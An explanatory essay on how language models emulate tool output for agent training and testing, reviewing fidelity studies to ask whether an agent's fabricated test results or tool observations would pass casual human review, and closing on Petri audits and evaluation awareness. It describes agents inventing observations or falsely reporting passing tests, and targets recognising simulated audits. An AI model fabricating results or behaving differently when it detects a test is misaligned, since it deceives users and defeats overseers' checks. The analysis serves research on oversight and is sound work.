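# What the realism of emulated tool output shows about an agent's fabricated observations

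## Tool calls, emulators and fabricated observations

A language model produces a likely continuation of a passage, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers put software around the model, called the harness, that can search a database, run a program or send an email when the model requests it. The model and harness together make up an agent. A tool call is the model's structured request for such an action. The harness runs the call and inserts the result, called an observation, for the model to read. A transcript is the full record of a session, including the instructions, model text, tool calls and observations.

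Real systems cost money, break down and can be damaged, so researchers often keep an agent away from them and have another language model write the observations that the real tools would have returned. This model is called an emulator, and the researchers know that its output is invented. A fabricated observation is a tool result, or a report of one, that an agent presents as real although no tool produced it. Several groups have measured how convincing emulators are. The case for treating their figures as a measure of how convincing a fabrication would be rests on what the two kinds of text have in common.

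### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the parts of the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a date bug in a small Python program and make sure the tests pass.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, a note on the working directory and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model.
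2. The model generates a tool call. This is a short block of structured text with the name of a tool (`shell`), the arguments (here the command `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests) and an identifier.
3. The harness runs the command. The tests execute on the machine and print their output: say, 41 passed and 1 failed, with the name of the failing test.
4. The harness appends this output to the prompt, as a separate item with the same identifier as the call, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
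5. The model continues from there, with a call that edits the program and another that reruns the tests, until it generates an ordinary message instead of a call. That message ("The date bug is fixed and all 42 tests pass") goes to the user and ends the turn.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and the result the developer's code returns, but never the code itself. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search, but the model still only requests the call.

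So the model's only information about the state of the tests is the text that the harness appends in step 4. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact notation for this. At step t the context is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), a string of observations o and actions a, and the agent chooses its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). Nothing in the formula depends on where an observation came from. If other text replaces oₜ, the next action follows from that text in the same way.

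A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex session grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Bolin explains that in an early version, the user triggered this by hand and the model's own summary became the new input. From then on, the model was working from its account of the test results rather than the results themselves.

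### Who writes the observation

In 2022 the loop was plain running text. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, one to six worked examples of labeled thoughts, actions and observations in sequence. For factual questions, the tool was a simple Wikipedia interface. A search returned the first five sentences of a page, and a lookup returned the next sentence that contained a given string.

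Yao and colleagues hand-sorted failed attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without a tool, and for none of the failures in the ReAct sample. This benefit depends entirely on the text under the "Observation" label coming from Wikipedia.

The format itself does not guarantee that an observation comes from the tool. A language model continues patterns, and in these examples an observation follows every search, so after writing a search, the model will most likely make up a result. In one of the paper's experiments, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers, training them to generate the observations as well as the thoughts and actions.

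LangChain, which maintains a widely used library for building agents, has a text-only ReAct agent that halts generation as soon as the model starts a new line with the word "Observation". The harness then runs the tool and pastes in the real result. According to a comment in the code, the stop is there to avoid hallucinations. Developers can switch it off, for instance when a model does not support it, and the model can then invent an observation and continue to a final answer. LangChain now describes this code as old and poorly suited to production.

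Structured tool calls move the safeguard into the format. The model's response ends with the request, and the application then runs the tool and writes the result into a separate block. The model never gets a turn to write in that block. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has a unique identifier that matches the result to the call. The name ReAct is still used for agents that work through tool calls. The agent in *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a loop of tool calls until the model calls a special tool to submit its work.

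### How an emulator works

An emulator deliberately has a language model write the tool's output. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) built an early one to generate training data for small models without collecting and verifying hundreds of working web services. They took names and brief introductions of services from a public list and had ChatGPT write full documentation for each. Language models then played the user, the assistant and the tool, so none of the services had to work. This produced 3,938 sessions with 426 tools.

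When the assistant model in ToolAlpaca made a call, ordinary code first checked its format and parameters and turned it into a network request. The emulator then received the tool's specification and the request. It was instructed to validate the request, respond in the specified format, return an error when appropriate, and fill the response with realistic data rather than placeholders. The prompt had no place for earlier calls, so nothing in it kept responses consistent across calls. The assistant had the opposite instruction: "Do not make up any information." OpenAI models of the same generation filled both roles, and the difference in how they were supposed to handle missing facts came from the prompt.

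Current practice adds the history. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a different group, describe TRUSTEE, a method for training agents without any real tools at all. Their emulator prompt has four inputs:

- the interaction so far
- the agent's latest call
- the list of available tools with their descriptions
- a statement of what the user ultimately wants, which the agent does not see

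The emulator first checks that the tool exists, the required arguments are present and their types match. If any check fails, it writes an error message. Otherwise it writes a result, under instructions to use "concrete, specific data", stay consistent with what came before and avoid generic values. The prompt illustrates this style with an email address containing a person's name and a company instead of "user@example.com", and a long mixed string of letters and digits instead of "ID: 123". None of these examples is a real tool response, though other emulators are given recorded responses to imitate.

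The agent samples its action from π(aₜ | τ), where τ is the trajectory so far. The emulator samples the tool result from P(eₜ | τ, Ω), where Ω is the emulator's prompt, which includes the tools and the user's intent. No database or running program produces eₜ. If a booking the agent made three calls ago still exists in the next result, that is because τ includes the earlier exchange and the emulator continues it coherently.

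### Plausibility and accuracy

Tang and colleagues say that the output of TRUSTEE's emulator does not have to be factually accurate. Their example is a weather tool that returns light rain and 52 °F for Seattle on April 18. They argue that the accuracy of this report matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the returned fields and answers consistently. They cite ZeroSearch, an earlier project that trained search agents on simulated searches and reported results comparable to training on real search.

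For training, it is reasonable to rely on plausible tool output, but somebody in Seattle deciding whether to take an umbrella needs accurate output. Plausibility is how much an output looks like something the tool could have returned. Accuracy is how closely it matches what the tool did return, or would have returned, in that state.

In the coding example, `pytest` could plausibly print "42 passed" at any point in the session. That output would have been inaccurate before the agent fixed the bug, because one test was failing, but it is accurate after the fix. The string is the same in both cases, so the string alone doesn't show which case applies.

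Fabrication is a separate matter again, because it concerns where a result came from. An agent that skips the final test run and reports 42 passes has fabricated a result, even if the run would have shown 42 passes. Genuine output can look very odd, because real tools time out, return half a page or print unrelated warnings.

### Where a fabrication can sit

The most direct way for a model to fabricate an observation is to write it in the observation slot. In a text-only loop with no stop sequence, the model can write "Observation: 42 passed" where the output of `pytest` belongs, and a later reader sees an ordinary step. With structured calls, the model normally can't do this because the harness writes the tool result block.

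The remaining place for a fabricated observation is the agent's own prose. The model can write that it ran the tests and that all 42 passed when the transcript contains no such call, or when the call returned a failure. The final report is the obvious place for such a claim, because every turn ends with a message to the user and many users read nothing else, but the claim can also appear earlier. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) stress that agent hallucinations, which in their definition also include misread goals and faulty plans, arise at intermediate steps too, where they can spread and accumulate. A false claim can spread because the harness sends the model's earlier text back to it along with the observations, so a false sentence about the tests in step 6 is part of the context in step 7.

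An agent can also put a fabrication in a file. An agent asked for a test report might save a table of test names, timings and passes that no test run produced. As Bolin notes, a coding agent's main output is often the files on the machine, which the agent only announces in its closing message. The call that saves the table is real, and so is the harness's record of it. If the agent later prints the file to the screen, the invented numbers come back in the observation slot, through a genuine tool call with a matching identifier. That observation accurately reports what the file contains, but it is not evidence that anybody ran the tests.

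### The inference from emulators to fabrications

With these terms in place, the argument that links the emulator studies to the behaviour of agents runs as follows.

1. Emulators produce plausible observations.
2. An agent is the same kind of text generator as an emulator.
3. People who review an agent's work often judge it by its plausibility.
4. Therefore an agent's fabricated observations may pass casual review.

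The fidelity studies address only Premise 1, by comparing emulated output with real output or by asking judges to tell the two apart.

Premise 2 can be literally true. In one of TRUSTEE's main experiments, Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both as the emulator and as the agent's starting point. Agents also see a good deal of tool output in training. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories with its standard tools, such as the shell and the file editor, and these trajectories would normally contain results as well as calls.

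Premise 3 is about readers who do a casual review, which means reading a transcript or a final report for plausibility without running anything or consulting other records. A user who reads "all 42 tests pass" at the end of a long session and moves on to the next task has done a casual review, and so has a colleague who scrolls through the transcript and finds nothing strange.

The conclusion is tentative and applies only to casual review. It concerns what would happen to a fabrication once an agent had produced one, not how often agents fabricate.

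## Human raters comparing simulated and real tool responses

A simple way to test Premise 1 is to show people an emulator's response next to the real tool's and ask which looks more real. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *StableToolBench*, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the emulator. Other researchers don't use human raters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a rubric to score simulated output against the real response, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether a tool result is real. Human ratings are closest to the casual review in Premise 3, because a person reads the output.

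### The paired comparison in StableToolBench

Guo and colleagues built their emulator to repair ToolBench, an earlier benchmark of how well models use tools. ToolBench relied on thousands of public APIs, which let programs request data or actions from online services. Many of these services had since changed or shut down. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write test calls to them, only 44.4% succeeded, so an agent could fail a task simply because a weather service had closed.

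The replacement server first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. The emulator receives the API's documentation, the arguments of the current call and up to five stored examples of earlier calls with their responses, but not the rest of the session.

For the comparison, which they call a "Turing Test", Guo and colleagues sampled 70 APIs that still worked and paired real responses with simulated ones. Three annotators read a description of what each API does and answered three questions about each pair:

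- Which response is more like an actual API response overall?
- Which keeps more closely to the format in the documentation?
- Which better fulfils the instruction, going by the documentation?

Annotators comparing simulated and real tool responses could call a tie. Guo and colleagues report that the annotators could not tell the two apart very well, that ties were common, and that annotators tended to favour the simulated responses as more lifelike.

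The annotators' lean towards the simulated responses is odd, because a perfect copy of the real APIs would have given them no reason to lean either way. It suggests that they noticed a difference and took it as a sign that a response was real.

The emulator's instructions probably explain this result. The prompt instructs GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty, to write roughly 100 to 200 words "containing rich information", and to ignore any stored example that is null or unhelpful. Suppose the call asks for the weather in Oslo. The real service might return a numeric condition code, an empty wind field and two undocumented fields. The emulator would return an orderly record with every documented field filled in. The emulated record deserves to be preferred on format and relevance, since both questions are about how well a response fits the documentation. On the overall question, an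 annotator who has never used the service can only compare the response with a general idea of what an API returns, which is probably tidier than what most APIs actually return.

An agent's fabricated observation may benefit in the same way. A model that invents a test run is unlikely to include a warning about an outdated library or a test that took unusually long, and a reader who expects clean output won't notice their absence.

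The sample also favours the emulator somewhat. On the server, GPT-4 Turbo fills in for APIs that no longer respond, but each pair needed a real response, so the comparison could only use APIs that did. The stored examples for a dead API may be out of date or missing. The sample is also small. If the annotators had picked the simulated response in exactly half of the 70 pairs, the 95% interval for the underlying share would run from about 39% to 61%. Having three people judge each pair reduces the effect of one person's taste but doesn't add pairs.

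### A sensible temperature

Guo and colleagues state openly that they do not require the emulator to return the same answer as the real API. In their example, a question about today's weather, the emulator only needs to produce a reasonable temperature, not the real one. Tang and colleagues later took the same position on TRUSTEE's forecast for Seattle.

A sensible temperature may not help somebody who needs the actual one. Suppose any value from 5 to 20 °C is sensible for a city on an October afternoon, and the true value is 12 °C. A number drawn at random from that range is within one degree of the true value about 13% of the time. Otherwise it is off by more than a degree, and an annotator applying the standard of Guo and colleagues would still have no grounds to reject it. The annotator can reject responses that aren't sensible, such as 45 °C or a street address in place of a temperature.

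An invented tool response can get a high realism rating whether it is right or wrong. Its chance of being right depends on how many answers are plausible. Thousands of account balances would look reasonable, so an invented balance is almost certainly wrong. But an invented test result for a small program may well be right, because far fewer results are plausible.

StableToolBench also reports pass rates with some tools disabled, but these are weak evidence that its emulator is realistic. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools and had their server respond instead, the pass rate of one GPT-4 Turbo agent went from 73.2% to 74.2%, and that of a GPT-3.5 agent from 49.1% to 49.0%. But the server answered between 76% and 97% of calls with stored responses, depending on the agent, when they measured it. The pass rate is also a poor guide to accuracy, because GPT-4 Turbo graded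 each answer by judging whether it solved the task, and an answer with a made-up but sensible temperature can look like a solution.

### From a single response to a session

Raters can also judge simulated responses without comparing them to real ones. In a made-up example, one rater checks 50 simulated outputs against the documentation and finds 45 of them (90%) reasonable.

A sample of 50 leaves a fair amount of room around the 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, is

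(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the sample size, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, it runs from 0.786 to 0.957, or about 79% to 96%. So the true rate of reasonable outputs for this imagined emulator could be as low as four in five. The interval only allows for the luck of which 50 outputs came up. It makes no allowance for a lenient rater, and with a single rater there is no second opinion to compare.

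A whole session is less likely than a single response to be free of doubtful output. If 90% of responses are reasonable and each is independent of the others, a run of ten has about a 35% chance of containing no doubtful response. At the two ends of the interval, that chance is 9% and 64%. Independence is a rough assumption, since an emulator that misunderstands an API is likely to get all of that API's responses wrong, but errors still have more chances to appear in a longer session.

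An agent that fabricates tool output may need only one response to pass as real. In the coding example, an agent that skips the final test run has to invent only that result, and the rest of the session's output is genuine. The relevant figure for that agent is the rate for a single response.

An emulator would be easy to spot if it returned the same text whatever the arguments. Guo and colleagues checked for this by making five different calls to each of 60 simulated APIs. Only two of the APIs gave the same response to more than one call.

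### The 2026 ratings of a masked diffusion model

The 2024 results describe a prompted emulator with no memory of the session. Deshpande (2026) tested a more recent design in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*. "World model" here means an emulator that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's action. An ordinary language model writes its response from left to right, whereas a masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each gap. For example, in a delivery record with a fixed arrival date, it can fill in the depot first and then the service and fee fields that come before it.

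Deshpande, of Patronus AI, trained several such models on 239,403 recorded sessions in nine environments, including software engineering and customer service. The agents in those sessions included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each emulator receives the environment's starting state, the session so far, the tool descriptions, the domain's rules and any special instructions, such as to make a tool fail.

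Deshpande recruited four raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each with at least two years' experience with LLM-based agent harnesses. The guidelines also called for a computer science degree and experience both using and building agents, included a five-sample qualifying task, and banned the use of AI. The raters scored 100 responses from SDAR, one of the masked diffusion models. Each item showed a conversation that ended in an action, followed by the predicted response.

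| Scale (1 to 5) | What a 5 means | What a 2 means | Mean | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Looks exactly like a real API response | Structure or values implausible for the domain | 4.75 | 0.932 |
| Outcome correctness | Right type of outcome and all key facts | Wrong type of outcome, such as success where an error was due | 4.25 | 0.891 |
| Training utility | Correct, consistent and realistic | Wrong type of outcome or badly hallucinated structure | 4.50 | 0.901 |

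The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Values around 0.9 are high, so these scores don't depend on one generous rater.

The raters judged "outcome correctness" without checking responses against what the tool had returned, so it differs from accuracy as defined earlier. Their instructions were to rate each response independently of the expected output, since a real tool may return an error on one occasion and a result on another, and to focus on whether the output was valid and could appear in a realistic situation. A rater could mark down a refund that went through for an order the customer had never placed, but could not tell whether a bank balance was right if it appeared nowhere else in the conversation.

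Even on this lenient test, the raters scored correctness half a point below realism. They found responses that looked like real API output but had the wrong outcome or facts for the conversation.

The averages don't show how bad the worst responses were. A mean of 4.25 for correctness could come from a quarter of the ratings at 5 and the rest at 4, which would mean only minor factual errors. It could also come from three quarters at 5 and a quarter at 2, where the emulator predicted the wrong type of outcome. A realism mean of 4.75 could likewise include up to about 6% of ratings at the bottom of the scale.

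The raters named some recurring faults. Numbers came back as text or in the wrong numeric type, API keys were corrupted, and some web search results were unrealistic or had no basis in the conversation. Two raters noted that the simulated tools tended to keep returning errors once any earlier call had failed. A developer might spot a quantity returned as `"5"` instead of `5`, but most people skimming a transcript would miss it.

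### How far the newer emulators have come

The 2024 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable because StableToolBench's annotators chose between a real and a simulated response, while Deshpande's raters saw only simulated ones. We therefore don't know how a real API would have scored with Deshpande's raters. It might have scored below 4.75, given how the 2024 annotators reacted to real output. Still, Deshpande's raters were experienced and had been told that every response was a prediction, and they rated most of the responses at or near the top of the realism scale.

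Progress is clearer in the models available to simulate tools. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that open-source models could not yet simulate APIs well, so they relied on GPT-4 and hoped to replace it with a trained open model. SDAR is a publicly available model that Deshpande fine-tuned for the task. Guo, Cheng and colleagues also turned to training in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, using request and response pairs from more than 7,000 APIs. Their stated aim is to simulate real responses accurately, which is stricter than producing a reasonable temperature, as in their earlier paper.

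### From one response to a real review

Both studies asked people to judge one response at a time, with the documentation or the conversation available. Simulated output usually looked right to them, which is decent support for Premise 1 as it applies to a single result.

Emulators do worse as sessions get longer. Deshpande also ran automatic checks on the emulated state, and the pass rate fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25 for the masked diffusion models, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the left-to-right models. In a separate analysis of training sessions, the diffusion emulator corrupted a unique identifier in 2.9% of turns. These errors are hard to notice because a wrong order number looks like a real one unless the reader remembers or looks up the original.

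Neither study describes raters who knew the particular systems whose output they judged. Deshpande's raters had general experience with agents. An engineer who runs the same test suite every day knows that it takes nine seconds and always prints the same warning, and would probably doubt a report of 42 passes in 0.3 seconds with no warning. To fool that engineer, a fabricated output would have to get details right that an outsider would never check.

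The raters also faced no consequences for being wrong. A person about to send a payment based on a tool result may check it much more carefully than a paid annotator does. But most casual review happens under worse conditions than these tests. StableToolBench's annotators were asked to compare a simulated response with a real one shown beside it, while someone scrolling through an agent's transcript has no second version and usually no reason to suspect that a result is invented.

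## Simulated responses scored against the real tool's output

Deshpande's raters had no real responses to check the simulated ones against. Researchers who have recorded a real call can make that comparison:

1. They run the call on the real tool and save the result.
2. They give the emulator the same call, along with the tool's documentation or the session so far.
3. They score the difference between the two results.

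The third step is the hard one because two correct outputs can differ. A server may return the same records in another order, and no emulator could predict a process number the operating system has just assigned. Some researchers count the words the two outputs share, some check only whether both calls succeeded or failed, and some have a language model grade the simulated output by comparing it with the real one.

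An emulator also lacks the real tool's access to hidden state, which is everything in the system's files, records and settings that the session hasn't shown. If emulators still write convincing output, they should score higher for form than for facts, and the gap should be widest where the facts depend on hidden state.

### Following the documentation and matching the response

Guo and colleagues built MirrorAPI in 2025 as a trained emulator to improve on the prompted one in StableToolBench. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses. Most of the work went into calling real APIs, but GPT-4o also wrote some pairs imitating the real ones. The emulator receives an API's documentation and a request.

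Guo and colleagues scored each simulated response in two main ways. First, GPT-4o graded it from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the documentation and the request. They also showed GPT-4o the real response, but told it to ignore how similar the two were and to give any reasonable response a 10, so this score roughly measures plausibility. The second score, BLEU, measures how many runs of one to four words in the simulated response also occur in the real one, with a penalty for brevity, and reaches 100 when the two are identical.

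The table gives results for successful calls. "New" APIs were absent from MirrorAPI's training data, and "familiar" APIs had the most training examples.

| Simulator | Documentation score, new APIs | BLEU, new APIs | Documentation score, familiar APIs | BLEU, familiar APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 19.2 | 6.11 | 12.1 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 35.6 | 8.76 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 13.4 | 4.58 | 10.0 |
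| Qwen2.5-7B without the training | 2.99 | 7.5 | 3.33 | 7.7 |

On new APIs, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, wrote more plausible responses than MirrorAPI, but MirrorAPI's were closer to the real APIs' responses. Which simulator ranks first therefore depends on whether the ranking uses plausibility or similarity to the real output.

MirrorAPI's documentation score is about a fifth lower on new APIs than on familiar ones, and its BLEU score is about half as high. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a larger drop in BLEU makes sense. Documentation describes what a reasonable response looks like, while an emulator can also learn from recorded responses how an API usually responds and some of the data behind it. When Guo and colleagues trained MirrorAPI further on 110,700 samples from StableToolBench's store of real calls, its BLEU score on other calls from that store rose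 from 27.1 to 84.9.

BLEU is only a rough guide to accuracy. If a simulated response matches a 20-word real response except for an account balance in the middle, it scores about 86, although the balance may be the only thing the user wanted to know. A response with the right balance in different words could score much lower. Guo and colleagues also compared the meaning of the two texts by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between them. The gap on new APIs was narrower by this measure, with MirrorAPI scoring 69.9 and o1-preview 65.6, so part of o1-preview's low BLEU score probably comes from wording and layout rather than wrong facts.

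The test is also easier than real use. Much of the documentation was poor, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o filter out pairs in which the real response didn't match the documentation. This removed the responses that would be hardest for an emulator to predict from documentation.

### Errors and error codes

A tool's documentation rarely covers every way a call can fail. On failed calls to new APIs, o1-preview's documentation score dropped to 1.81 and GPT-4o's to 2.06. MirrorAPI, whose training data included about 10,000 failed calls, scored 8.28, with a BLEU score of 89.9. All the APIs came from one online marketplace, and many of them probably word their errors the same way.

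Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, looked at errors more closely. They wanted to test agents on personal applications such as Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars, without relying on real users' accounts. They sent valid and deliberately broken requests to the real tools, recorded the responses, and had a language model write a Python program to reproduce each tool's behaviour. Their baseline simulated the tools from documentation alone.

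To compare them, Wang and colleagues used 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, of which 25 had succeeded and 25 had failed. Before each comparison, they rebuilt the state the real server had been in. If a call added an event to a calendar, that calendar had to exist in the simulation too. Otherwise a simulator could handle the request correctly and still fail because a record was missing. A language model then judged whether each response amounted to a success or a failure.

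| | Code-based simulator | Documentation-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeeded in simulation | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed in simulation | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |
| BLEU (here from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.23 |

With only 50 test calls, the 95% Wilson interval for the baseline is 44% to 71%, so the baseline may have been no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a call would work. The interval for the code-based simulator is 84% to 98%. Its score could be somewhat too high if the recordings used to write the programs included any of the test calls.

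The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to constraints it had hallucinated. It also accepted eight calls that the real server had refused. When it returned an error, it tended to use a generic template, whereas Lark returns a specific code in a nested structure.

Suppose Lark rejects a request with a numeric code that means the user lacks permission to edit a calendar, and the baseline returns "Invalid request parameters". Both errors are believable, but nobody could tell from the second that the request was fine and the account lacked permission.

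The 94% shows how accurate a simulation can be when it has both a record of the tool's behaviour and the right state. A language model wrote the programs, but ordinary code then produced each response and looked up the rebuilt state, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately a language model writes observations.

### Five scores for each response

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, which the Qwen team at Alibaba published in June 2026, covers a wider range of tools. Its seven domains are:

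- tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services
- web search
- the command-line terminal
- software engineering
- Android phones
- web browsers
- desktop operating systems

The last three are normally visual, so the team represented their screens as text.

The team had strong agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text-based domains, work on tasks from established benchmarks in real environments. From these sessions they took 2,170 test cases. In each case, the emulator receives the session so far and the agent's latest action, and predicts the next observation. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real observation and grades it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

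- **Format:** it follows the tool's layout, such as valid JSON or the right shell prompt.
- **Factuality:** its file contents, search results and other facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** it agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** its style, values and pattern of response resemble those of the real environment.
- **Quality:** it leaves out nothing important and isn't padded.

The team averaged the five grades and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the responses were correct. The table shows scores for the four text-based domains, and the last column gives the average over all seven domains.

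| Emulator | MCP | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 56.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.31 | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 | 54.74 |
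| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.07 | 30.21 | 52.47 | 59.07 | 54.57 |

Qwen-AgentWorld-397B is Qwen3.5-397B with extra training as an emulator, which raised its average by about four points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is small, and part of its training rewarded high grades on the same five dimensions. General-purpose models with no special training for emulation do almost as well.

Search is the weakest domain for every model in the comparison. The best score there is 37.82, compared with 54.66 in web browsers, the next weakest domain.

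The simulated responses score higher on form than on facts. All three judge models the Qwen team tried gave the highest grades to Format and Consistency and the lowest to Factuality, with Realism and Quality in between. The same pattern appeared during the training of a smaller emulator, Qwen-AgentWorld-35B. Over 440 steps of reinforcement learning, its Consistency grade rose from 2.81 to 3.10 and its Factuality grade from 2.03 to 2.26. Factuality had the largest relative gain but remained the lowest of the five grades throughout. Format made nearly all of its gains in the first 90 steps.

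### Facts the judge doesn't check

GPT-5.2 applied a lenient standard to some facts. The judge's instructions for the terminal state that the emulator has no access to the real environment's state, and can know only what the session has shown or created. They divide the output accordingly:

- Text that follows from the command and the session, such as the contents of a file the agent wrote earlier, must match exactly.
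- Anything that already existed, such as the files in an old directory or the version of an installed program, only has to have the right form and be plausible.
- Times, process numbers, memory addresses and similar data only need a valid form and a reasonable value.

The instructions for software engineering and MCP tools similarly allow for data specific to a session or a private account. This is fair, because marking an emulator down for a random process number would only add noise. But Factuality isn't the same as accuracy, so an emulator can list the wrong files in a directory and still get full marks for Factuality if the files are believable.

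In the emulator's search results, the address for a film's page on IMDb, an online film database, changed during training from one containing the identifier tt2333444 to one containing tt2988794. The Qwen team presents this as a gain in realism, but both identifiers look valid, whether or not either belongs to the film.

In another example, the emulator gave two identical files the same SHA-256 hash, a long string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files do have matching hashes, but a language model is very unlikely to calculate a real SHA-256 hash without running code, so the string itself was probably invented.

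### How much of the gap comes from hidden state

The low Factuality grades can't come entirely from hidden state, because the judge excuses many errors of that kind. Emulators also get facts wrong when the session contains the information they need. The Qwen team ran separate automatic checks on cases chosen because the right output depended on an earlier turn, such as reading a file after changing it. In the terminal, the best model passed 56.1% of these checks, though such cases are harder than a typical turn.

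Models did better when the terminal was supposed to return an error, such as when a command tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of those checks. The checks required an appropriate error signal, which is easier to produce than the exact contents of a file after several edits.

Search gives more direct evidence about hidden state, because its results depend on an enormous, changing collection of pages that the emulator can't look up. Emulators score much lower on search than elsewhere in the benchmark. Stricter grading may explain part of the gap, since the judge's instructions for search lack the broad allowance for unseen content and require an exact match to the facts and sources in the real results. Still, search is the closest the benchmark comes to grading emulators on facts they can't see.

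The Qwen team also trained agents on simulated MCP tools. Training with ordinary simulation lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in 32 applications, from 32.4 to 31.5. The team attributes the drop to a lack of grounding in the emulator's responses. When the team added instructions on how the simulated tools should respond, the score reached 36.1. But those instructions also deliberately introduced difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results, so the gain can't be attributed to better information alone.

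There is therefore good evidence that simulated output can be plausible without being accurate, but the evidence that hidden state is a major reason for this is more indirect. A cleaner test would divide the facts in each real observation into those the session had revealed and those it hadn't, then require exact matches for both. The Qwen rubric doesn't do this, because it accepts any plausible value for most of the hidden facts.

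### A real and an emulated directory listing

To see which errors a reader could find, suppose an agent saves a 53-character note as `summary.txt` in a directory that existed before the session, then lists the directory. Nothing earlier in the session shows what else the directory contains.

The real tool returns:

```
total 20
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 8120 Apr  2 09:14 q1_sales.csv
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 7954 Jul  1 09:20 q2_sales.csv
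-rw-r--r-- 1 root root   53 Jul  6 14:02 summary.txt
```

An emulator returns:

```
total 16
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 10482 Apr  3 10:31 q1_sales.csv
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root    61 Jul  6 14:02 summary.txt
```

| Error in the emulated listing | Could a reader of the transcript know? | Treatment under the Qwen rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong size and date for `q1_sales.csv` | No | Acceptable if plausible |
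| `q2_sales.csv` is missing | No | Acceptable as a fact, but may lose marks for completeness |
| `summary.txt` has 61 bytes instead of 53 | Yes, by counting the characters in the agent's earlier call | Wrong, because the session determines the size |

Emulators can avoid the last error. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the emulator counted a file's characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly predicted a size of 53 bytes. A correct size would make this listing look more trustworthy, but `q2_sales.csv` would still be missing.

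The missing file is also the error most likely to matter. An agent that used the emulated listing to add up the year's sales would leave out the second quarter. Its total would be consistent with everything in the transcript, so somebody would have to check the real directory to find the mistake.

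## Language models asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones

Nobody reading the emulated directory listing could know that `q2_sales.csv` was missing. But a session contains many tool results and the agent's actions in response, and a reader who sees all of it might conclude that the tools weren't real without being able to prove any single result wrong. Several groups have tested whether language models can do this, in order to improve safety tests in which one model invents the tool results that another sees.

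### How a Petri audit works

Petri is an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. Researchers use it to see how a model behaves in situations that would be dangerous or slow to set up for real, such as an agent finding evidence of fraud in a company's files. Three models take part:

- The auditor receives a short description of the scenario, called a seed instruction. It writes the system prompt, defines the tools, plays the user and writes the result of every tool call.
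- The target is the model under test. It talks to the simulated user and makes tool calls.
- The judge reads the finished transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

The auditor is therefore an emulator that also writes the rest of the target's environment. If the target lists a directory, the auditor makes up the files. If the target then opens one, the auditor makes up its contents, which have to fit the listing.

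An audit is only useful if the target behaves as it would with real tools. A target that recognises the simulation may behave better than usual, and the researchers would then underestimate the risk of deploying it. They call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

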